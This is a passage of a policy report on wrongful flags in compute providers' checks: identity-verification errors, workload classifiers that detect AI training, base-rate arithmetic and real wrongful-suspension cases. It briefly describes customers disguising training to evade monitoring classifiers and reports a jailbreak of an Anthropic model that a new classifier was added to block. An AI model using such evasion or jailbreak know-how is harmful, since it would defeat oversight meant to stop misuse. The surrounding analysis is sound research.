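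Error rates sometimes differed between groups. One product rejected 15.8% of people overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin. Two products, including the best performer, showed no statistically clear difference between groups, so accuracy and fairness do not have to conflict.

The true rates could be higher, because Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway through and may have had more trouble with the technology. They could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed, whereas a real customer who failed could often try again in better light. The study also doesn't report how many impostors each product caught, so readers can't tell whether the product that rejected half of all genuine people was unusually strict or just inaccurate.

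A company makes the problem worse, because the provider may have to check several people. Suppose a start-up has four directors and owners, each has a 10.5% chance of rejection, and the errors are independent. The chance that the software rejects at least one of them is:

1 − 0.895⁴ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such companies would fail on the first attempt, even with the best product in the study. This result is only an analogy for compute providers, and large customers would probably fare better. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that getting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, whose staff would then know the customer. A small customer that signs up online has no contact at the provider who can vouch for it.

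### How often classifiers mistake other work for training

Research on workload classification does concern AI chips, but so far it comes from laboratories. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier classifiers that were about 95% accurate and doubted that they would do as well on a working cloud. The earlier researchers had mostly run the test programs themselves, on standardised software and a few kinds of machine, while real customers are much more varied. The studies published in 2026 report better accuracy but share this weakness.

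In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify AI training from nine measurements that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Some runs trained models, some did inference (running a finished model), and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or simulating the motion of stars. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time but mistook 3.06% of the non-training work for training. They expect that a compute provider would demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, to spare legitimate customers. The provider would then miss more real training.

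The 3.06% is a share of 30-second stretches of computing, not of customers. A day has 2,880 of these stretches, so if the mistakes were spread evenly, an innocent customer whose chips worked all day would be wrongly flagged about 88 times. But the mistakes probably cluster, so most innocent customers might never be flagged, while one whose program resembles training is flagged all day.

Two experiments on a single Nvidia H200 chip show how badly errors can cluster. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%. The non-AI work covered 25 simple conditions,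 including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip, but no complete scientific program like the university's climate model.

Because some customers may deliberately disguise their training, Gargiulo and Kulp published two classifiers, one that had learned only from ordinary work and another that had also learned from disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested both on new recordings of a chip processing users' prompts, the first stage of answering them. The first classifier mistook 2.4% of this permitted work for training, and the second mistook all of it.

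This test was not quite fair to the tougher classifier, because Kimpson's recording equipment had different settings and the AI model was more than twenty times smaller than any Gargiulo and Kulp had used. But a provider that installed somebody else's classifier would face similar differences. Gargiulo and Kulp had also included prompt-reading among their examples of inference, so the classifier was not seeing a completely new kind of work.

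Kimpson's own method starts from the customer's declaration. The inspector records what the declared work looks like on the chip and later flags anything that looks different. The method wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second stretches when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. Kimpson then required three flags in five consecutive readings before raising an alarm, which left one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was generating text for less than half an hour of that time, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during text generation.

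The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of them, the check flagged every second of prompt-reading. In a rougher trial that used recordings from about four minutes of a single day, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A customer that began a new, lawful project could therefore set off the alarm until someone recorded that work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish a violation. A provider that suspended customers automatically would be treating the alarm as proof of a violation.

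Researchers have tested detection across whole data centres only in simulations. Kimpson and colleagues generated artificial power readings because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their detector caught at least 96% of training runs when they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent five-minute readings. They chose the 1% rate, and it would hold in a real data centre only if the data centre behaved like the simulation. Combining a whole day's readings worked much better, with 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. But combining readings helps only when errors occur more or less at random. If a climate simulation's power use followed the same pattern as a training run's, it would do so all day, and additional readings would make a false alarm more likely.

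Classification may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could look more alike as developers spend more computing power on running finished models. A classifier that is accurate today would then start making mistakes even if no one changed it.

### What nobody has measured on a commercial cloud

None of these studies observed a commercial cloud's ordinary customers. Rahman and Tajdari used cloud machines for many of their runs, but they ran only their own programs. There appears to be no published figure for how often cloud providers confuse a customer with a namesake, misread its ownership, mistake its lawful computing for AI training or punish it for what a thief did. There also appears to be no figure for how many customers they drop without checking.

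A provider could measure some of this fairly safely by running a new check for a few months without acting on the results. It would then investigate the flagged customers, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the check had missed. Much of the technical data already exists. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that companies like theirs often collect it to improve their services. Finding out what each customer was actually doing would be harder, because providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data. The provider would have to ask some customers to show what they had run, and those who agreed might not be typical.

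## How low an error rate has to be

Even without measurements from a commercial cloud, it is possible to work out how rare wrongful flags must be before anyone can rely on one. The answer depends on the software and also on how many of the provider's customers are breaking the rules. Three quantities matter:

false positive rate = innocent customers flagged ÷ all innocent customers

false negative rate = violators missed ÷ all violators

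precision = violators flagged ÷ all customers flagged

If the X-ray company wanted to know how strongly a flag suggests that it broke the rules, it would ask about the check's precision, the share of flags that are correct. A check can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

### Why rare violations make most flags wrong

Take an invented provider with 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are violators, so the base rate is 0.2%. Its software detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers:

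violators flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18

innocent customers flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

precision: 18 ÷ 118 ≈ 15%

The software classifies 99% of customers correctly, yet 85% of the customers it flags are innocent. There are 499 innocent customers for every violator, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than correct ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the software would flag only about 10 innocent customers and precision would rise to 64%, but more than a third of the flags would still be wrong.

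Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects computer intruders. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a detector that is right 90% of the time on a network where 1% of traffic is an attack. About 92% of its alarms are false, and people may start to ignore it or switch it off.

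Laboratory results for AI chips can mislead for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a precision of 97.39%, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were AI training. It detected 98.90% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If these rates applied to the invented provider's customers, the classifier would flag all 20 violators and about 305 innocent customers, a precision of 6%.

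Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also gives a probability that a chip is training a model, and a provider could flag only chips with a high probability. But they gave training and other work equal weight when they built it, so a reading of 90% means a 90% chance of training only if half of all work is training. If only one customer in 500 is training, the same reading means a chance of less than 2%.

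A provider can improve precision without better software by checking only its largest customers. Suppose ten of the 20 violators are among the provider's 300 largest customers. Checking only those 300, at the original 1% false positive rate, would produce 9 true flags and about 3 false ones, a precision of around 75%, but it would miss the ten smaller violators. Egan and Heim accepted a similar trade-off when they set a high compute threshold, because they thought that monitoring every AI model would collect too much information to be useful.

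The other way to improve precision is to have a person look at each flag. Suppose the reviewer clears 90% of the innocent customers and correctly keeps 95% of the violators:

| Check | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positive rate | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| The same, after review | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.1% false positive rate | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| The same, after review | 17 | 1 | 94% |

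Adding the reviewer helps about as much as making the software ten times more accurate. But the 90% is optimistic if the reviewer has only the information the software used, because someone who looks at the same two fund names and risk score may well reach the same result. If the reviewer cleared only half of the innocent customers, precision after the 1% check would be 26%. To do better, the reviewer needs new information, such as the fund's registration papers or a conversation with the customer.

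### How sure a provider should be before it cuts someone off

Whether 15% or 63% is high enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a customer is guilty, C_FP the cost of a wrongful cut-off and C_FN the cost of a missed violation. Leaving the customer alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and cutting it off has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Cutting off is cheaper when:

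(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Medical researchers use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 20%.

Suppose a wrongful cut-off by the invented provider costs $5 million, mostly in losses to the customer, and a missed violation costs society $500 million. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. A flag with 15% precision is well above this, and cutting off all 118 flagged customers would cost the innocent ones about $500 million while preventing $9 billion of harm.

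On these figures, even the human review only about breaks even. The reviewer releases about 90 innocent customers, which saves $450 million, but also releases 0.9 violators on average, which costs $450 million. A cleared customer still has about a 1% chance of being guilty, which is almost exactly the threshold.

Lawyers have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces its use for standards of proof to papers by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969, and traces the objections to Tribe in 1971. Günther (2026) still defends it in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise expected "justice costs".

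A legislator who wants at most one wrongful cut-off for every ten correct ones can't guarantee it just by choosing a standard of proof, because the number of each kind of error also depends on who is accused. If a provider had no violators among its customers, every cut-off would be wrongful, however high it set the threshold. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many people take this to mean that jurors should be 91% certain (10 ÷ 11). *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) disputes that inference.

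Export law sets a higher bar than 1%, since "knowledge" of a forbidden use requires at least awareness of a high probability, and it would be odd to call 15% high. A provider that ignored a flag with that probability could appear to be avoiding the facts, so it has good reason to investigate, but the flag alone hardly obliges it to cut the customer off.

### How a cheap restriction changes the sum

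The 1% threshold is for a provider that can only cut off the customer or do nothing. Suppose it can also halve a flagged customer's computing speed for two days while it investigates. The slowdown costs an innocent customer $50,000 and limits the harm a violator can do in that time to $10 million instead of $500 million. The same formula now gives two thresholds.

Restricting costs an innocent customer $50,000 more than doing nothing, and prevents $490 million of harm if the customer is guilty:

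0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 490) ≈ 0.01%

Cutting off costs an innocent customer a further $4.95 million, but prevents only the last $10 million of harm:

4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 10) ≈ 33%

The provider should therefore restrict a customer on slight suspicion but cut it off only if the probability of guilt is above 33%. A flag with 15% precision now leads to a restriction. If the reviewer upholds the flag, the probability of guilt rises to 63% and the provider cuts the customer off. The initial restriction costs the 100 innocent customers a total of $5 million, compared with $500 million if the provider had cut them off immediately.

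A restriction stays cheap only if it ends, because at $25,000 a day it would cost an innocent customer as much as a cut-off after 200 days. The provider could restore full speed to the customers whom the reviewer clears and watch their usage more closely for a while. This would cost those customers almost nothing and give the provider another chance to catch the violator it released.

The $10 million figure is plausible for a 90-day training run, since the customer can't finish the model during the two-day investigation. It would be far too low for a customer already using a finished model to attack a hospital's computers, and the provider might have to stop that customer at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* reaches a similar compromise for computer intrusions. It finds that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless,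 and proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### Why a provider acts too readily

So far the sums have counted everyone's costs, but a provider deciding what to do will mostly count its own. If it fears a fine for a missed violation and pays nothing for a wrongful cut-off, its threshold is:

0 ÷ (0 + fine) = 0

It would cut off a customer on any suspicion at all.

In practice, a provider that cuts off a customer also loses that customer's business. The fixed-sum maximum for a civil fine was $374,474 in January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. If the business is worth $20,000 in profit, a fine of that size would put the provider's threshold for a cut-off at about 5%. That is higher than the 1% that suits a $500 million harm, so a provider that feared only this fine would be too lenient.

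But BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. If a provider thought that one missed violation would lose it a business worth $200 million, its threshold would fall to 0.01%. The base rate among its customers is 0.2%, so it would do better to drop them all, flagged or not. It would more likely drop whichever group it considered riskiest. Fear of penalties can therefore lead to de-risking even when checks cost nothing.

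Large fines do happen, but the known examples involve companies that ship goods. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and quotes a US official who thought the legal maximum was too low. It also reports a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies, which is closer to a cloud provider's position. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* says Applied Materials was fined the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, and that most settlements are lower.

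*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models the same skew in banking. In the model, a bank sees a signal about whether a transfer is money laundering and decides whether to report it. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns little more than whether there was a report. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is too high, the bank starts reporting transfers that look innocent. In the extreme case it reports everything, which is as useless to the government as reporting nothing.

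In the invented example, investigators with time to check 100 of the 118 flagged customers would find about 15 violators. If the provider reported all 10,000 customers, the investigators could still check only 100 and would probably find none.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a false alarm costs the bank something. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder, which already makes the bank more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well would push the bank into reporting too much.

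The evidence for this is mixed. Takáts notes that American fines and reports both rose while prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from a regulator can evidently improve reporting under some conditions. This is less reassuring for cut-offs, because they always affect the customer, even when needless, while a needless report may never do so.

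A regulator could correct the skew without making the provider pay the full cost of every mistake, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If a provider paid $50,000 for a wrongful cut-off and $5 million for a missed violation, its threshold would be 1%, the same as society's when those mistakes cost society $5 million and $500 million.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

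To set penalties like these or check a provider's claims, someone has to count the mistakes. The obvious measure is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a larger provider suspends 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in a year. If 100 of them appeal and 40 win, the overturn rate is 40%.

Between 4% and 94% of the suspensions could have been wrong, even if the provider decides every appeal correctly, because nobody has examined the 900 customers who didn't appeal. If all of them were guilty, 40 of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong, and if all of them were innocent, 940 were. The false positive rate, which is the share of all innocent customers who were suspended, would be between 0.04% and 0.94%.

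Innocent customers have more reason to appeal, but some will move to a competitor instead, and a violator with a good lawyer may appeal too. The overturn rate also depends on how the provider handles appeals. A provider that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero, while one that used a form so long that only customers with overwhelming proof completed it might have a rate of 90%. These factors can also affect the overturn rates that online platforms publish.

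Random audits avoid the problem. An independent auditor could pick 200 of the 1,000 suspensions at random and investigate each one, whether or not the customer appealed. If 30 of the 200 customers turned out to be innocent, the auditor would estimate that 15% of all suspensions were wrong, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Missed violators are harder to count. The first invented provider's 1% check leaves two violators among the 9,882 customers it doesn't flag. An auditor who investigated 500 of these customers at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the violators. It would probably be cheaper to have testers open accounts that the check should catch.

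### How many cases an audit needs

A regulator might reasonably demand a false positive rate below 0.1%. To test for this, an auditor would run the check on customers already known to be innocent and count the flags. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no flags among n innocent customers is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the true error rate were 0.1% or more, a test of 3,000 cases would show no errors at most about one time in twenty. This is an example of the rule of three, under which a test with no errors in n cases allows 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. With a single false flag, the test would need about 4,700 cases to support the same conclusion.

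The laboratory studies are far smaller than this. Only 420 of Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 recordings of ordinary work showed anything other than training, so even a perfect score on those 420 would only have shown that the error rate was below 0.7%. Many of the 420 were also repeats, with ten recordings for each of 17 AI models answering prompts and 25 other conditions. If the classifier tends to get all ten recordings of a condition right or all ten wrong, there were effectively only 42 independent tests, and a perfect score would only show that the error rate was below about 7%.

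Real providers have the same difficulty with their largest customers. A neocloud with 300 such customers could check them all in a year without a mistake and still show only that its false positive rate was below 1%. Reaching 3,000 cases would take ten years, and by then both the software and the customers would have changed. Several providers could combine their results if they all used the same check, but a mistake that depended on one provider's records or equipment might not show up in the total.

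A provider with a few hundred large customers cannot credibly promise an error rate of 0.1%, so it should have a person review each case before any cut-off. Review is practical at this scale because a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about three of 300 customers in each round of checks, and the provider's staff probably already know whom to call.

### Whether a possible catastrophe justifies any error rate

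Someone worried about the worst uses of AI might object that a hundred wrongful cut-offs are a lesser harm than missing one violator who could help kill millions of people. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites such dangers as reasons for the November rule, including the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

If a missed violation costs $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Even a customer that the 1% check did not flag has a 0.02% chance of being a violator, which is 40 times the threshold. The argument would therefore justify cutting off all 10,000 customers without running a check.

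The formula should use the average cost of a violation, but $1 trillion is the cost of the worst one. The November rule also covers an unlicensed data centre that serves a Chinese company running a customer-service chatbot. If one violation in 10,000 led to the trillion-dollar catastrophe and the rest did no harm, the average cost would be $100 million and the threshold about 5%. If half of the violators would find another provider after a cut-off, the harm prevented would average $50 million and the threshold would be about 9%.

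Nobody knows these probabilities, and the result is very sensitive to them. If one violation in 100 led to the catastrophe, the threshold would fall back to 0.05%, or 0.1% after allowing for violators who go elsewhere. So the objection can't be dismissed, especially when there is specific evidence that a customer is trying to build a weapon.

A complete freeze prevents as much harm as a permanent cut-off for as long as it lasts, so the provider can stop the work quickly by freezing the account, then hold the review while the chips are idle. The remaining danger is that the reviewer wrongly releases a violator. For the most serious suspicions, the provider could ask a second person to investigate independently before it restores access, though this might keep an innocent customer offline for another day or two. False flags make this harder, because reviewing innocent customers takes time that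 reviewers could spend on dangerous ones.

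## Wrongful suspensions by cloud services and online platforms

Nobody has published a false positive rate for suspensions at a cloud provider, but some suspended customers have described their cases. Most of the detailed accounts involve Google Cloud. Because it is a compute provider, these cases are closer to the X-ray company's than cases from social media or banking are. As far as outsiders can tell, though, Google was looking for fraud, hijacked accounts and stolen computing power, not enforcing an AI rule.

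### SSLMate's three suspensions

SSLMate manages website certificates, which let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Some of its customers keep the settings for their web addresses at Google Cloud, so SSLMate needs limited access to their accounts there. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, set up this access in a way Google's documentation suggested. For each customer, SSLMate creates a login for software inside its own Google Cloud project, and the customer gives that login permission to use the relevant settings. If Google suspends SSLMate's project, the logins stop working.

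*Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes each of the three suspensions. The first was in May 2024, according to Boing Boing, and Google sent no notice. The company's connections to its customers' accounts began to fail, but Ayer did not find out straight away because the error messages appeared only on the customers' screens, where an error usually means that the customer has made a mistake. When he tried to open the console, the website where Google Cloud customers manage their projects, he found only a message that his account was disabled.

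Google's support staff required him to write from the email address attached to the account. He did, but the message bounced because Google had disabled that address. When he wrote from another address, the staff at first refused to deal with him. They also asked for his project IDs, which he could look up only in the console.

After several more emails and a phone check, Ayer could log in again, but two projects were still suspended, including the one his customers depended on. The next day Google locked him out again, with a different error message. Twelve hours later Google emailed him that it had reinstated his projects, but he still could not open the console. Everything worked again seven hours after that. Nobody told him what had triggered the suspension or how to avoid another.

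He added an automatic check to warn him if many of the connections failed at once, and it alerted him on Friday 24 October 2025. This time he could log in, and he then received emails saying that Google had reinstated each project, though it had never told him they were suspended.

The check went off again a week later. The console now showed a terms-of-service violation in one project and offered an appeal form, which Ayer submitted that Friday. On Sunday he received an automated email saying that Google had suspended SSLMate's access completely. On Monday his blog post about what had happened reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Google restored most of the projects shortly afterwards and the rest within hours.

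The appeal may have succeeded on its own. Google promises, in a help page about malware warnings, to answer appeals within two business days, and Monday was the first business day after Ayer's Friday appeal. That is a normal office timetable, but SSLMate's customers were without the service all weekend.

Google never explained the violation, so no one outside the company can rule out that SSLMate had broken some rule. But Google restored access each time without telling Ayer to change anything. One customer's connection also kept working through all three suspensions, although it relied on the same suspended project as the others. That seems inconsistent with a considered decision to stop something harmful.

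Ayer decided that he could no longer depend on Google for live services, but both alternatives had drawbacks. Customers could each give SSLMate a permanent key to their accounts, which is easy to set up but could be stolen, or they could use a safer system that takes seven steps to set up instead of one. Ayer chose the safer system. A less careful company might have chosen the key, and Google's attempts to prevent abuse would then have made that company's customers less secure.

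### Google's 2018 promise and the Railway outage

Google had tried to fix this problem years earlier. In June 2018 it shut down the systems of a company that used Google Cloud to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, the company received many emails about "potential suspicious activity" when everything was already off. Google would delete the project unless the company resolved the matter within three business days. The customer, writing anonymously, wondered what would have happened if the person whose card paid the bill had been on leave.

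The following month Google announced that it would end automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline, for example by invoice. It would delay suspensions for established customers who paid online, and have a second person review the case before suspending other customers. It also promised 24-hour chat support for customers who received a notice. Giving established customers more leniency makes sense because fraud is rarer among them, so a flag is more likely to be wrong.

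On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google suspended Railway, a software-hosting company and an established customer. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) relayed a report that Railway spends an eight-figure sum with Google Cloud every year. The 2018 promise covered suspensions for fraud, so Google may not have treated this suspension as a fraud case, or the policy may have changed since.

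According to *Incident Report*, by two Railway employees (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC. By 22:19 its engineers had identified the cause as Google's suspension of Railway's account. They filed an urgent request with Google at 22:22 and contacted their account manager there, and Google restored the account at 22:29. The report puts the suspension at 22:20, which can't be quite right if engineers had already identified it. The suspension lasted about 20 minutes at most, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

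After the account was restored, all of Railway's servers at Google were still stopped and their disks were still inaccessible. The last disk came back at 23:54, and the network came back about an hour and a half later. Railway then had to restart its services in stages, because a rush of delayed jobs could have overwhelmed them.

Railway also ran some customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware. Those machines kept running, but Railway's network found them through a directory it kept at Google. When its temporary copies of the directory began to expire at 22:35, the machines became unreachable too. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) put the number of Railway users at 3 million. Users could not download backups of their data without Railway's website, which was also down. One customer described an emergency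 move to Microsoft's cloud the next day.

Railway accepted full responsibility for a design that let one supplier take down its entire service. A better design would have limited the damage, but it would not have prevented the outage for customers whose software was hosted by Google.

An AI training run is also slow to restart. If the neocloud suspended the X-ray company for 20 minutes, the engineers would have to get their 500 chips working together again, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since. If the neocloud had rented the chips to someone else in the meantime, the engineers might wait much longer. A warning before the shutdown could prevent these delays, but even an appeal that succeeded in minutes would come too late.

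Railway counts as one wrongly suspended customer in a false positive rate, although its suspension cut off millions of people. Any measure that counts only a provider's direct customers will understate the harm when one of those customers is a cloud company.

TechRadar later learned that Google acted because it had found a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and that it had already warned affected users that it might lock them out. But Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google contacted no individual customers before it acted. Both statements could be true if Google had warned other customers and not Railway. Neither company has explained what in Railway's account looked like mining.

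### Suspensions by AI services

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to finished AI models, also suspend customers automatically. They are a close analogy for compute providers because some of the misuse they look for, such as hacking, is also a target of AI rules. The analogy is imperfect because their customers pay for a model's answers and have no control over the chips.

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic shut down more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email mentioned a breach of its usage policy without giving details, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo's staff lost access to Claude, their past conversations with it, and its connections to their other software. Patricio Molina, one of Belo's executives, complained on X, and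 access returned after 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also reported that the suspension was a false positive. Neither outlet found out what caused it.

OpenAI admitted on its status page that an error had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a log of the company's status updates, dates this to 5 June 2026. OpenAI had identified a problem by 14:20 UTC and reported at 19:09 that it had restored access, though it was still sorting out subscriptions and credits. It did not say how many accounts were affected or what the error was.

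A fault like this affects many innocent customers at once, which makes error rates harder to interpret. A provider could measure a very low false positive rate over six months of testing, then wrongly suspend thousands of people in one afternoon because of a faulty software update. Capping the number of accounts the software can suspend per hour without human approval would contain the damage. A cap might also have helped Railway, since Google's action that day covered many accounts.

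Some suspensions are designed to affect more than the person under suspicion. In its documentation for models with advanced hacking skills, OpenAI warns that a whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. If the organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. A neocloud could offer the same arrangement to a customer like Railway, though Railway would have to share information about its own customers.

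Government pressure also increased false positives in an AI case. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The Miami Herald reported that the company accepted more false positives on routine programming requests in return. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model. These mistakes do little harm, because the programmer still gets an answer and keeps the account.

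### Medical photographs and visits to Iran

Consumer platforms are a more distant analogy because they have far more users than any compute provider. Most of those users pay little or nothing, so losing one barely affects the platform's revenue. But journalists have documented some of these platforms' mistakes in more detail than any mistake by a cloud provider.

Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a San Francisco father, whom Hill called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals with his phone because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. A doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal.

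Mark lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number, which were all with Google. Without the email address and number, he could not receive the security codes he needed to log in to other companies' services. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police investigated. The officer found that Mark had committed no crime, and sent him a letter because Google had cut off his phone number and email. Mark forwarded the police findings to Google, which still refused to restore the account. When Hill asked about the case, Google stood by its decision.

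Google's software flagged the photographs, and an employee looked at them before the company reported Mark. But the employee apparently saw the images of a child's genitals without the messages from the nurse. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who lost his account in nearly the same way after a paediatrician asked for photographs. Human review did not catch either mistake, but a reviewer who could read a doctor's note and had the authority to act on it might have.

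Slack's mistake in December 2018 is closer to the ownership and location checks in AI rules. Slack, a workplace messaging service, had updated how it located users to comply with US sanctions. It then closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran and other sanctioned places, including some who lived in Canada or the United States and had only visited. Some thought Slack was punishing them for being Iranian. Slack replied that it had not considered nationality or ethnicity and had mainly used IP addresses.

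Slack apologised within days and restored accounts. It also announced a narrower rule: it would block connections from a sanctioned country but leave the user's account open for their return. The sanctions hadn't changed, and Slack could apparently comply with them without closing a traveller's account. A neocloud could do the same for the researcher whose VPN passes through Hong Kong, refusing that connection and asking her to use another.

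### Meta's bans in 2025 and its error estimates

In the summer of 2025, large numbers of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, which asked Meta about three of them. Meta apologised to those three and restored their accounts. It acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with individual accounts.

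Meta is unusual in having published an estimate of its own error rate. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed millions of posts and other items every day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

Meta then relaxed some of its rules and stopped using automatic removal for less serious violations. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which means that nearly 13% of Instagram removals could have been wrong. It also estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure makes mistakes seem almost negligible because it measures them as a share of all posts rather than of removals. A regulator that asked a provider only for its "error rate" could receive either kind of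 figure.

These estimates cover posts and comments, so they can't show how many account closures were wrong. An account could be less likely than a post to be wrongly removed if Meta required several violations before closing it, or more likely if one mistaken accusation of child exploitation was enough. Outsiders also can't check the figures. Published counts of appeals are another source of evidence about platform errors, but they have their own distortions.

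The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta funds to review its decisions, mostly ruled on individual posts in its early years. In January 2026, more than five years after it began work, the board announced its first case about permanently disabling an account. Meta had banned an Instagram user who had repeatedly broken its rules, including by threatening a journalist. Meta also asked the board how to treat people fairly when it disables their accounts.

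### Why a mistaken flag is so hard to undo

One flag on an account often disables unrelated services. Google once suspended the account of DocGraph, a health-data company, because of a problem with one server. Business Insider's *Google Cloud shut down this guy's business* reported that the company lost access to all its servers and data. In November 2026, a developer named Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the freeze stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings.

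The X-ray company faces the same danger, since its half-trained model is stored in the account it uses to access its chips. A neocloud could cut off access to the chips and still let the engineers download their work. It would have a good reason to refuse the download only if the model or the data was dangerous or stolen.

Customers also struggle to find out what they are accused of. DocGraph's founder explained in a blog post (Trotter, in *Google intrusion detection problems*) that the company's notice identified the faulty project by a long number nobody there recognised. The staff probably lost a day working out what it meant. Google told them to appeal by clicking a button that did not exist.

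Even a specific reason can be misleading. On 28 November 2026 Google disabled a developer's account. *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out* (El Khyat, 2026) names him as Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at Railway. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Google told Dunnagan that someone seemed to have used the account together with others to break its policies, and that a bot might have created it. But Dunnagan later explained that the trigger was a long period of inactivity followed by the start of a trial subscription. If he had answered the notice point by point, he would have been trying to prove that he was human, when the useful reply was that he had not used the account for a while.

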